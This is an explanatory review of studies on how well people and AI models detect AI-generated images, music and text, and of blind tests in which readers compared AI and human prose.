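Later tests with art-trained judges give little reason to expect a large lead over other people. *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images* (Velásquez-Salamanca, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, 2025) compared 90 people with 71 visual professionals, who had formal education or at least two years' work in fields such as photography, design, film or advertising. Everyone judged eight stock pictures and 24 AI images made in March 2024 from similar descriptions. Professionals identified 62% of the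 AI images and the others 60%. The professionals did better mainly because they mistook fewer human pictures for AI, 17% against 25%. Their d′ was about 1.2, against 0.9 for the others, a much smaller difference than Ha's team found.

Huang, Shen and Gan (2026), in *Judging AI-generated paintings*, used a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, and selected its output strictly. They made 120 candidate images based on six paintings, and kept one for each painting that followed its composition closely and had no obvious defects. In March 2025, 356 people looked at the six pairs and picked the AI image in each. Choosing between two pictures is easier than judging one alone, so the conversion from accuracy has an extra factor:

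d′ = √2 × z(share of correct choices)

| Art background | People | Correct choices | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 46.6% | −0.12 |
| Some | 221 | 58.4% | 0.30 |
| Professional | 57 | 52.6% | 0.09 |

Only the middle group did reliably better than chance. The professionals' average could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 59%, so they may have a modest lead over people with no background, but not one as large as the 16 points in Ha's test. The test also used only six pairs, and results varied widely among them. For a portrait by Frans Hals, 86% of people correctly picked the AI version. For Grant Wood's *American Gothic*, 67% thought the original was the AI image, despite its fame. Huang and colleagues suggest that Wood's smooth surfaces and stiff, symmetrical figures may match what people now expect from AI.

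So the advantage seen in early 2024 has not held up as a general rule, and the newest AI art in these tests dates from March 2025. People can still detect some images from newer generators. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), ordinary adults correctly identified photographs of faces and AI portraits 85% of the time. The portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, as available in July 2025. People who reported more exposure to AI did better. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), Pavão chose difficult cases and carefully selected images from Midjourney, and his 165 participants were right 54% of the time on average. The two studies also used different generators, but the gap of about 30 points suggests that the choice of images can matter at least as much as their date.

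AI models have also become good at telling AI-made portraits from real ones. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models that can read images on 198 real and AI-made portraits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 92% correct, compared with 88.5% for adults in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also averaged 92% and caught every AI portrait, so it must have labeled about 16% of the real photographs as AI. Like the artists, it identified AI images more reliably than human ones.

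### Musicians and other listeners

Experience seems to have helped more in a recent test of music. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) took songs that users of the AI music service Suno had shared on Reddit and paired them with songs by independent musicians from a collection that predates such services. Each pair contained one AI song, but the 308 listeners could answer that AI had made the first song, the second, both or neither, or that they couldn't tell.

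When listeners picked one song as the AI song, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, no better than guessing, and 66% of the time for similar-sounding pairs in the same genre. These figures exclude the 43% of answers that didn't pick one song, which were all wrong or undecided. Counting every answer, listeners identified the AI song about a third of the time.

The researchers then estimated how much each listener's background mattered, holding the other factors fixed. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of a correct answer of those who had played for less than a year. Knowing about AI music services multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Formal musical education didn't help. It appeared to lower the odds, but that effect disappeared when the researchers left playing experience, which is closely tied to education, out of the model.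 Listeners who explained their choices by citing the vocals or technical aspects of the sound were right more often.

Musical training may help less when those cues are missing. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 short melodies to 71 people with musical training. Some melodies came straight from a small AI generator built on one composer's vocal melodies, some were AI melodies the composer had revised, and the rest were entirely his own. Listeners had to choose among the three origins, and their answers were close to chance for the AI melodies, whether revised or not. They recognized the composer's own melodies 45% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%. Chang and Jing didn't test untrained listeners, so their experiment can't show whether training gave even that small advantage.

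## Telling AI text from human text

Most readers can barely tell AI-written text from human text, and with poetry they have done slightly worse than guessing. A few people can do it very well. The best-documented are five freelancers, most of them editors or writers, who regularly used ChatGPT for writing. Specialists reading about their own subject have mostly scored near chance. These results suggest that knowing how AI writes helps more than knowing the subject, but few of the experiments measured both.

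### Lay readers

The best-known failure to tell AI text from human text involves poetry. *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (Porter and Machery, 2024) used five lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. It compared them with the first five poems ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in each poet's style, without selecting the best. Each of 1,634 people judged the ten poems for one poet, and their accuracy was 46.6%, or a d′ of about −0.17. A negative d′ means that readers noticed a difference between the two sets but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The effect was small, and readers agreed with one another hardly more than chance would produce (κ = 0.005), so many answers were probably guesses.

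A simple rule does much better on the same poems. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, points out that ChatGPT nearly always wrote rhymed four-line stanzas, whichever poet it was meant to imitate. His rule calls a poem AI-made if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. It gets 88% of both the AI and the human poems right, a d′ of 2.3. Davis devised the rule after studying these poems, which flatters it, but it also correctly passed 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology. (He noticed too that one of the "AI" poems was really Chaucer's, because ChatGPT had copied out the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*.)

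Readers seem to have taken signs of AI writing as signs of human writing. Every line rhymed in 89% of the AI poems and only 40% of the human ones, but readers were, if anything, more likely to call a fully rhyming poem human. Porter and Machery also suggest that people took their own liking for a poem as a sign that a human wrote it. In a second experiment, readers rated the AI poems higher on 13 of 14 qualities. Experience with poetry didn't improve detection, but 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, so the experiment included few regular poetry readers.

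*Can Humans Tell?* reports that 1,054 people rated news texts on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and that AI and human texts received about the same average rating. This is weak evidence because about 98% of the texts came from AI models. If the 2,318 ratings followed that mix, only about 46 were of human texts, too few to rule out a modest difference. The reported counts are also inconsistent, since the stated minimum of five texts per person would make at least 5,270 ratings. The paper reports that people familiar with fake news were more accurate, but with so few human texts, anyone who was generally suspicious would have scored well.

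Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, used a more balanced set of 500 texts in ten genres, half by people and half by language models. Their 214 participants were right about 59% of the time, a d′ of roughly 0.45, close to what crowdworkers managed with AI art. They did better on factual and highly structured texts. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy was lower, between 50% and 52%, on self-presentations (texts in which people describe themselves).

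Readers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. In the poetry experiment, more confident readers were slightly less accurate. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, an experiment with 254 Czech speakers, found that people who got no feedback did worse than chance on the answers they were most certain about.

### Five readers who could tell

Russell and colleagues tested how well the best human judges can spot AI text. They took 150 articles from American publications such as *The New York Times* and *Smithsonian Magazine* and had language models write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Readers got the articles in five batches of 60, half of them AI-written, and wrote a paragraph explaining each verdict.

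GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the second. For the third, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. The fourth batch used o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. Before the fifth, the researchers paid the readers to list the clues they relied on, and compiled a guide from their lists. They then told o1-pro to write articles that would pass as human work to someone using that guide.

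Four people who didn't use AI for writing read only the first batch. They did little better than guessing, while the five frequent users made few mistakes. The paper's table and text give different false-alarm rates for both groups. For the first group, the table gives 51.7% and the text 52.5%, a difference of one judgment in 120. For the frequent users, the table gives 4.0% and the text 3.3%. The frequent users' individual scores add up to five false alarms in 150, so 3.3% is correct.

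The frequent users went on to read all 300 articles. The table shows the share of AI articles each of them caught, and the last column shows their false alarms over all five batches.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 7% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 12% |
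| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

Russell's team also used the first batch to select the readers, keeping only those who labeled at least 54 of its 60 articles correctly, so their scores on it were bound to be high. On the other four batches, which are a fairer measure, the five readers caught 85.5% of the AI articles on average and mislabeled 6.2% of the human ones. That is a d′ of 2.6 instead of 3.3, still well above the 1.87 of the experienced artists who judged AI images.

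Most of the misses came from Reader 3, who did well on the earlier models but mistook almost everything o1-pro wrote for human work. o1-pro used more contractions and colloquial phrases, and Reader 3 treated informality as a sign of a human writer. Reader 3 mentioned formality in none of the explanations for the second and third batches, but in two-thirds of those for o1-pro and 83% of those for its disguised articles. The readers were never told which answers were wrong, so Reader 3 could not discover the mistake.

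The majority vote almost completely hid this failure, and got 299 of the 300 articles right. If five judges each make mistakes at a rate e, independently of one another, the majority goes wrong only when at least three of them do:

P(majority wrong) = 10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote will therefore be wrong about 0.9% of the time. The real readers differed in skill, but the same calculation with each reader's own error rate in each batch gives about 1.3 wrong verdicts in 300, close to the one that occurred. So the five seldom went wrong on the same articles, probably because they looked for different things. Reader 1 noticed recurring names, Reader 4 paid attention to how an article flowed, and Reader 5 to whether the quotations sounded natural.

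A majority vote helps little when the individual judges have little skill, though. A panel of five people who are each right 52% of the time would be right about 54% of the time.

### What the readers noticed

The five readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. The less experienced readers also paid attention to vocabulary, but they suspected any fancy word, whereas the frequent users knew the particular words that models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The less experienced readers also thought a neutral tone pointed to AI, so they mistook many human journalists' writing for AI text. Human writers make more small errors than AI, but these readers expected people to write more grammatically.

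Even the better clues, such as vocabulary, can mislead readers. When the frequent users mistook human articles for AI text, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve". Reader 2, who relied heavily on vocabulary, caught fewer AI articles when Claude wrote them and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that batch. Paraphrasing didn't remove the telltale words. Readers mentioned them in 88% of their explanations for the paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for GPT-4o's originals, perhaps because GPT-4o also did the paraphrasing.

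Some of these clues are faults that an editor would object to, such as interviewees who all speak in the same voice, overexplained points, or a cheerful ending that repeats the article. Others have nothing to do with quality, such as the name Emily or Sarah, which appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Someone who learns to spot AI text learns to look for both kinds, but the second kind can disappear with the next model, as the invented names largely did when o1-pro began using the names of real people.

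Readers in other languages have noticed similar differences. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) collected judgments on about 9,000 examples in nine languages. The readers found that human texts contained more exact figures, names, places and dates, and that AI texts in languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Japanese lacked local cultural and religious detail. Human texts also varied more in length, structure and tone.

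People may also respond to features that simple measurements miss. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot's help and warned about half of them that a detector would scan the result. Judges shown one piece from each group chose the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time, although the two groups' texts didn't differ in word variety, sentence structure or use of pronouns. With only 21 pieces, however, one or two unusually natural ones could account for the result.

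### Specialists in the subject

The review by Ramos includes many specialists who couldn't do what those five freelancers did. Eight spine surgeons couldn't tell AI-written personal statements from applicants' own. Forty-five psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell AI-written advice from advice by other experts. Sixty-three university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones, a d′ of about 0.5. Twenty university English instructors spotted machine translations only 28% of the time, so they must have taken most of them for human work.

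Ramos counts only 2 of 24 results for text as clearly above chance, but this tally makes the failure look more uniform than it was. The margins of error depend on the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each one judged. To count as above chance, 20 raters had to average at least 72%, and eight raters at least 85%. With two raters, even a perfect score wasn't enough. The tally therefore excludes the two physical-therapy raters, who had near-perfect scores and agreed almost completely (κ = 0.92). It also excludes two poetry critics who both identified an AI poem, though two people can easily be right about one poem by luck.

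Still, most specialists' scores were low by any method. Across the studies of application statements, academic manuscripts and essays, average accuracy was 58%. The near-perfect accuracy of the two physical-therapy raters is hard to explain, because 17 members of a medical school's admissions committee did much the same job with 56% accuracy. The AI statements may have been cruder in the physical-therapy study, or its raters may have known what to look for.

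Whether people are looking for AI also matters. In one of the two clear successes, participants who knew that their chat partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know.

### Whether familiarity with AI is what matters

The comparison between freelancers and surgeons suggests, but does not establish, that familiarity with AI text matters more than knowledge of the subject. Ramos's table lists the specialists' professions but not how much they used AI, so some of those who failed may have been regular users. The five freelancers may also have had an easier task, because they read general journalism, which takes no special knowledge to understand.

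Better support comes from other people who know AI text well. Wang and colleagues tested 19 researchers, students and practitioners who worked with language models, and these readers averaged 87.6% on texts in their native languages. They weren't specialists in most of what they read, which included peer reviews, government reports and news. However, most had the easier task of picking the human text from a pair, many results come from a single reader, and the experiment had no comparison group of people unfamiliar with AI.

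Applied linguists couldn't reliably identify AI-written research abstracts in an experiment cited by Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, which suggests that expertise in language is not enough. Teaching experience seems to help a little. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* cites a comparison of teachers marking essays by learners of English, in which experienced teachers were slightly better than novices at telling AI text from human text when the essays were good. They couldn't do this with weak essays, perhaps because they didn't expect an AI to write badly.

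Using AI often is not enough to make people good at spotting AI text either. How often the Czech readers used AI did not predict their accuracy, whether or not they got feedback. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* reports that, when nobody had raised the possibility, heavy AI users were no more likely than others to suspect that a message they received was AI-written.

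These results fit together if people learn to recognize AI text by seeing text they know is AI-generated. Someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts gets this practice every day. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes or computer code gets much less of it, at least for articles and essays. The Czech experiment supports this explanation, because its participants improved when they were told after each pair which text was human. After only 17 pairs, they had been right 65.1% of the time overall, compared with 55.4% for people who got no feedback (d′ of 0.55 against 0.19). They still did far worse than the freelancers.

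Nine readers are too few to show how common the freelancers' skill is. Their scores were not luck, since someone guessing would almost never get 54 of 60 articles right. But Russell and colleagues later recruited ten similar people and only four passed the screening, which is consistent with a pass rate anywhere from about 12% to 74% among such people. The screening was also strict. It began with five articles that had fooled most of the first group of readers, and anyone who got two wrong was rejected. A person with a 70% chance of getting each of those five right would have failed nearly half the time.

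A more convincing experiment would, for example, give the same surgical abstracts and the same amount of time to surgeons who regularly edit AI text, surgeons who don't, and equally experienced editors from outside medicine. It would also have to report the scores of everyone recruited, including those who did badly.

### Text length and reading time

The freelancers also had more to read than people in many other experiments. Their articles ran to several hundred words, while the Czech texts had about 100. If every stretch of text gave equally strong and independent evidence, sensitivity would grow with the square root of the length:

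d′ for n stretches = √n × d′ for one stretch

By this formula, a text seven times as long would raise the d′ of the Czech readers without feedback from 0.19 to about 0.5, so length alone is unlikely to explain the freelancers' 2.6. The four less experienced readers in the freelancers' study are better evidence of this. They also read full-length articles, but they looked for the wrong things, and their d′ was only about 0.1.

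People who know what to look for seem to do worse on very short texts. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, one Arabic speaker classified 50% of tweets correctly, while another test, with Arabic news, gave 93%. The tweets came one at a time and the news in pairs, so the difference in task probably explains part of the gap. The type of text also matters. A Vietnamese reader scored 51% on Wikipedia passages and 80% on news, choosing from pairs both times. Wang's team suspects that models imitate Wikipedia especially well because they saw so much of it in training. The team also cites an earlier experiment in which 203 people identified social media comments correctly 78% of the time but news only 57%, so shorter kinds of writing aren't always harder.

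Reading time has been less informative. The Czech readers' response times didn't predict whether they were right. Russell's readers spent five to seven and a half minutes on each article, including the time to highlight clues and write an explanation. They had a week for each batch and could stop whenever they liked. That may have helped them stay alert, since *Can Humans Tell?* reports that accuracy fell after about 30 texts in a row.

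### Newer models

Newer AI models don't always write more like people than older ones do. Kendro and colleagues compared essays by 240 people with 120 by four versions of ChatGPT, all answering the same exam question. They measured vocabulary in six ways, including how much it varied and how soon words recurred. The two newest versions, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed from the human writers more than the older ones did. The human writers' vocabulary didn't differ reliably by education or by whether English was their first language.

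Text written by the models of late 2026 still contains traces that software can detect. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested language models and commercial detectors on about 36,000 documents. One co-author is a researcher at Pangram, which sells one of the detectors. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram's detector each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none. Older language models did much worse. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o averaged 55% at judging who wrote the prose, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

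The newer models can also produce explanations of their verdicts, which mostly cite features that earlier studies of AI writing had described. A practised reader could look for the same features, but Desai and colleagues tested no human readers, and nobody appears to have repeated the freelancer experiment with articles written by current models.

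## Blind comparisons of writing by experts and general readers

Readers may think an AI-written passage is worse than a human one even if they don't notice that AI wrote it. The main evidence on readers' preferences is an experiment by Chakrabarty's team. MFA-trained readers in the experiment preferred human prose, but that preference disappeared when the model was fine-tuned on each author's books.

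### How the experiment worked

Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited 28 writers, nearly all from American MFA programmes, to imitate 50 authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney, and paid them $75 per passage. Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose the authors and prepare a brief for each. The brief contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage by that author. For each author, three writers turned the summary back into prose in the author's style, which produced 150 human passages.

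OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes this as giving AI "simple instructions", but the models had as much guidance as the human writers. Each model wrote one passage per author, and the researchers paired every human passage with one of the AI passages.

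For the second part, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors. They bought the author's ebooks, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one. They then trained the model to produce the original passage from its summary, leaving out the passages it would be asked to write in the test. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which was compared with all three human imitations of the same author.

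The 28 writers were also the expert judges, though none judged their own work. The other judges were 516 college-educated general readers from Britain and the United States. Three of the writers and about 20 of the general readers judged each pair. For half of the 10,920 choices, judges saw only the two passages and compared their writing quality. For the other half, they compared the style of the two imitations with the author's real passage shown beside them.

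### What the two groups chose

The table gives the published odds ratios and the share of choices that went to the AI passage.

| Question and type of AI | MFA-trained readers, odds ratio | AI win rate | General readers, odds ratio | AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Style, prompted models | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Quality, fine-tuned model | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
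| Style, fine-tuned model | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

These odds ratios are the squares of the odds of choosing the AI, so they exaggerate the preferences. MFA-trained readers chose the human passage about two and a half times as often as the AI one, but the researchers describe this as "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human prose.

The averages for the prompted models hide a large difference between Claude and the other two. On quality, MFA-trained readers chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's passages 19% of the time each, but Claude's 43%. The margin of error for Claude runs from 33% to 54%, so these experts may not have preferred human prose to Claude's. General readers chose GPT-4o's passages 62% of the time, Claude's 60%, and Gemini's half the time. The experts and general readers therefore disagreed most about GPT-4o. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better from a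 prompt alone.

The experts' preference for the fine-tuned model is less certain than it looks. The researchers give a range of 52% to 64% for the win rate of 58%. Their method allows for one reader casting many votes, but not for several readers judging the same pair. If readers tend to agree about a pair, each extra vote on it adds little information. With m votes per pair, and treating κ as the correlation between votes, the number of independent votes is roughly:

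effective votes = total votes / (1 + (m − 1)κ)

The experts cast 270 votes on the quality of the fine-tuned passages, three for each pair. Because experts judging the same pair tended to agree (κ = 0.67), these votes are equivalent to only about 115 independent ones, which widens the range to between 49% and 67%. It may be wider still, because the 90 pairs contained only 30 different AI passages. The experts may therefore have had no real preference. However, the change for GPT-4o, from 19% with a prompt to 58% after fine-tuning, is too large to be due to chance. General readers' preference for the fine-tuned model is also well supported, since they and the experts together favoured its prose for 28 of the 30 authors.

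### Why a companion paper gives a stronger preference

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that experts preferred human writing to the prompted models' in 82.7% of cases, while the table above implies 73%. The companion paper counts pairs, assigning each to the passage that won at least two of the three expert votes, whereas the main paper counts individual votes.

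Human passages won 124 of the 150 pairs (82.7%), but the experts cast 123 of their 450 votes for AI passages. The 26 pairs that AI won account for at most 78 of those votes, so at least 45 came from pairs that AI lost by two votes to one. One of the three experts therefore preferred the AI passage in more than a third of the human victories. Majority voting doesn't show these dissenting votes. It also explains why the companion paper reports a win rate of 12% instead of 19% for prompted GPT-4o.

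The two papers also report different results after fine-tuning. The companion paper had 131 general readers, with five judging each pair, and found no significant difference between their preferences and the experts'. The main paper had 516 readers and found that general readers favoured the fine-tuned model more strongly than experts did, by 70% to 58% on quality. The larger sample makes the main paper's result more reliable, so fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the groups but probably didn't close it.

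### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that the MFA-trained readers disliked. Pangram, the commercial detector, flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages as AI-written but only one of the 30 fine-tuned ones. The prompted passages also contained more clichés. To count them, the researchers had a Claude model list possible clichés in each passage, and kept only those that two of the researchers independently accepted. Passages with a larger share of clichés tended to get higher AI scores from Pangram (correlation 0.60).

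MFA-trained readers were less likely to choose passages with high Pangram scores, but general readers were not. Chakrabarty's team estimate that clichés account for 16.4% of the link between the scores and the experts' choices before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards, so even by this estimate, most of what the experts disliked was something else.

The link between passages' scores and experts' choices is weaker evidence than it seems. Before fine-tuning, nearly all AI passages scored close to 1 and human passages close to 0, so finding that experts rejected high-scoring passages adds little to finding that they rejected AI ones. After fine-tuning, nearly every passage scored close to 0, leaving too few high-scoring passages to show whether experts still rejected them. The statistical model's estimate of how often experts would choose a high-scoring passage ranges from 37% to 89%.

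Fine-tuning also weakened GPT-4o's usual habits while teaching it those of a particular author. The results for individual authors suggest that better imitation does not fully explain the better prose. Readers chose the AI imitation of Tony Tulathimutte 18% of the time for closeness to his style and 56% of the time for quality. For Kazuo Ishiguro, the figures were 94% and 49%. Each figure comes from 72 votes, 63 of them by general readers. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking a model trained on one author to imitate another.

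When the fine-tuned model's first passage left out part of the summary or copied the original, the researchers generated a new one. They also had the ordinary GPT-4o correct grammatical errors, awkward phrasing and lapses in logic. The paper mentions no such editing for the human writers. The result therefore applies to a fine-tuned model with an automatic editor and some human checking.

It also applies only to preference. The companion paper says that fine-tuning "makes AI writing indistinguishable even to trained writers", but the judges never had to say which passage was AI-made. Pangram's failure to flag the passages doesn't show that the judges would have failed too, since people and software may rely on different features of the text.

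### The reasons readers gave

Readers had to explain each choice in a few sentences. General readers praised prose that flowed and was easy to follow, but this could partly reflect the on-screen instructions. These listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as qualities for all readers to consider, and defined fluency as "natural and smooth writing". They did not list originality or depth of character.

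The experts and general readers had the same instructions, but the experts wrote longer comments, averaging 126 words to the general readers' 79, and more often quoted the lines they were discussing. Higher pay may have encouraged this, since experts earned $7.50 for each comparison of quality and general readers earned about $15 an hour. But the experts also commented on different things, such as how the narrator's point of view shaped the story and whether an image supported the theme.

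One pair imitated Annie Ernaux describing a meal in an expensive restaurant. In one version, the narrator watches a confident girl eat yogurt and remarks that she herself didn't know what yogurt was in those days. In the other, she explains that she and her father felt uncomfortable in such luxury, and repeats the point about class. Two experts separately preferred the first version and objected to the explanations in the second. One found them condescending, and the other thought that withholding details involved the reader more.

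Lay judges sometimes disliked a feature that an expert admired. In one pair, an expert liked a passage for its "idiosyncratic narrative voice", full of internet slang that suited the main character. A lay judge preferred the other passage because they had to reread the slangy one to understand it. Another lay judge asked why the sentences were so "unbearably long" in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences.

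Experts and lay judges didn't always disagree, however. When a fine-tuned model imitated Marilynne Robinson, an expert and a lay judge both preferred its passage to the human one. The expert cited the rhythm of a series of short parallel clauses, and the lay judge cited a beautiful image.

Experts can also be drawn to easy prose. A few weeks after the comparisons, the researchers interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them cases in which they or other judges had chosen AI passages. One writer admitted to looking "primarily for just readability" and worried about having missed something more distinctive. Several were upset. The writers knew by then which passages were AI-made, so their explanations in hindsight may not reflect how they chose.

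### Whether expert taste is only convention

If MFA programmes teach a particular kind of prose, their graduates may prefer it because they learned to, and general readers have no reason to defer to them. Some of the writers in the experiment came close to saying this. One complained that the degree makes students write in a "very specific and sort of odd way", and that students arrive having read the same books. Another compared the sameness of AI prose to the "homogenizing impulse" of the programmes. The same 28 people were both the judges and the human competitors, so the experts were comparing AI prose with the work of people trained much as they had been.

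Experts agreed with each other more than general readers did about the quality of the prompted models' passages (κ of 0.41, against 0.08). This suggests that the experts were applying a shared standard, but that standard could be a convention. Two people who had both learned to avoid explaining a character's feelings would agree about the Ernaux passages whether or not the rule improves fiction.

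General readers' low agreement doesn't mean that their verdicts were random either. Averaging many votes can reveal a stable preference that is hard to see in any one person's choices. If κ again stands for the correlation between votes, the reliability of a panel of n readers is about:

reliability = nκ / (1 + (n − 1)κ)

The expected correlation between the vote totals of two panels is 0.62 for panels of 19 general readers and 0.68 for panels of three experts. A second panel of general readers would therefore agree with much of the first panel's verdict, almost as closely as a second panel of experts would agree with the first. Each group has a collective taste, but agreement within a group can't show whose taste is better.

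Once the models were fine-tuned, the experts no longer favoured the work of their fellow writers, so simple loyalty to writers with similar training can't explain their earlier choices. Their choices could still reflect the conventions they were taught, because the fine-tuned models had learned from authors whom writing programmes admire.

The experts' answers about style are harder to explain as convention, because readers could compare the imitations with the author's real passage. With the prompted models, experts judged the human imitation closer 71% of the time, while general readers split almost evenly. After fine-tuning improved the AI's imitation, general readers chose it 80% of the time. They could evidently recognize a strong resemblance, so the experts may have noticed smaller differences than they did. But there is no independent measure of which imitation was closer, and the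 experts might have given more weight to features their courses had taught them to value.

A better test would use experts with different training, such as genre editors or novelists from countries where few writers take MFAs. If they chose the same passages as the MFA-trained readers, the standard would not be limited to MFA programmes. All the experts in this experiment lived in the United States. The researchers wanted more experts, but some writers refused to work with AI researchers, so those who took part may have been less hostile to AI than most writers.

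Even if the taste shared by a literary magazine's editors is purely a matter of convention, they will reject work that doesn't satisfy it, so their judgment still determines whether AI prose meets the magazine's standard. Their judgment doesn't establish whether other readers would enjoy the magazine more if its editors had different taste.

### Short passages and imitation

A 450-word passage can show command of voice and sentence structure, but not whether a writer can sustain a plot or develop a character. The writer Mauk objects that readers don't go to a bookshop to buy a paragraph. He also suspects that people value clarity and simple rhetorical devices more in an isolated paragraph than in the same paragraph within a book. Chakrabarty's team chose the length partly because they thought models couldn't yet keep a long narrative coherent without human help. They argue that a longer work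 still has to sustain the quality that a short passage shows.

Stories can also differ in ways that the prose doesn't reveal. *StoryScope* (2026) compares human stories with ones that five language models wrote from the same 10,272 prompts. It uses 304 features of each story to train programs to tell human from AI fiction. The programs could still identify the AI stories by their narrative choices after the researchers had removed surface style. Readers of short passages have little chance to judge this difference, though it doesn't show that the AI stories were worse.

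The imitation task may also have put the human writers at a disadvantage. Wageman points out in *AI and beauty* that people asked to copy someone else's style can't use their own, and so may write worse than usual. The companion paper acknowledges that MFA-trained writers may not be good mimics, but notes that imitation has long been part of learning to write and that the writers could choose which authors to imitate.

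The researchers also left the original passages out of the comparison because judges might have read them before or found them online. A fine-tuned model's win over three imitations of Ishiguro therefore doesn't show that it can match Ishiguro. Both sides also worked from a summary of his passage, so neither had to invent what happened in it.

A less formal test avoided some of these problems. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes a quiz by the fantasy author Mark Lawrence with eight complete stories of about 350 words each, some by AI and some by award-winning authors. Readers couldn't reliably tell which were AI-made and preferred the AI stories. This suggests that AI's appeal to readers isn't limited to fragments or to copying a particular author. But eight stories is a small sample, and a 350-word story needs little plot.

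### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026, *The New York Times* published a quiz called "Who's a Better Writer: AI or Humans?" According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI text. They say this independently corroborates their findings. The result does agree with theirs, but the quiz has several flaws that a large sample can't correct.

*[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* explains that the quiz had five pairs of passages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received each human passage and wrote its own version. Readers split evenly on the first pair, which compared Claude's version with a passage from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*. With so many readers, the result for these five pairs is very precise. It is much weaker evidence about AI and human writing in general, because five other pairs might have given a different result. A quiz with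 100 pairs and 1,000 readers would be better evidence.

The choice of passages is also a problem. The blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, notes that the newspaper had asked AI "to choose an existing piece of strong writing", so Claude chose the passages it competed against. He thought some of them weren't especially good, and that readers of modern American poetry would recognize one at once. Claude's versions only had to work as short passages, whereas a passage from *Blood Meridian* was taken out of the context of a long novel. FlowingData (2026) suggests that longer texts would probably favour human writers, for now.

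The quiz was also not fully blind, because readers knew that one of the two passages was AI-made, though not which. Wageman, an English teacher, liked the simple style of the AI passage paired with McCarthy's and stumbled over his sentence "As well ask men what they think of stone." She guessed correctly that the difficult passage was human and chose it, although the instructions told her to pick the one she liked best. For the rest of the quiz she tried to detect the AI. Other readers may have done so too, and some may have guessed wrong, so the 54% figure may understate or overstate how much people liked Claude's prose.

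### What happens when readers know the author

People often like the same work less when they believe AI made it. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) reviews earlier experiments that found this for journalism, persuasive arguments, paintings and music. In one experiment, readers found metaphors more meaningful when the label named a famous poet, rather than a computer program, as the author. Wageman notes a similar pattern in Porter and Machery's poetry research, where readers favoured the AI poems unless they knew AI had written them.

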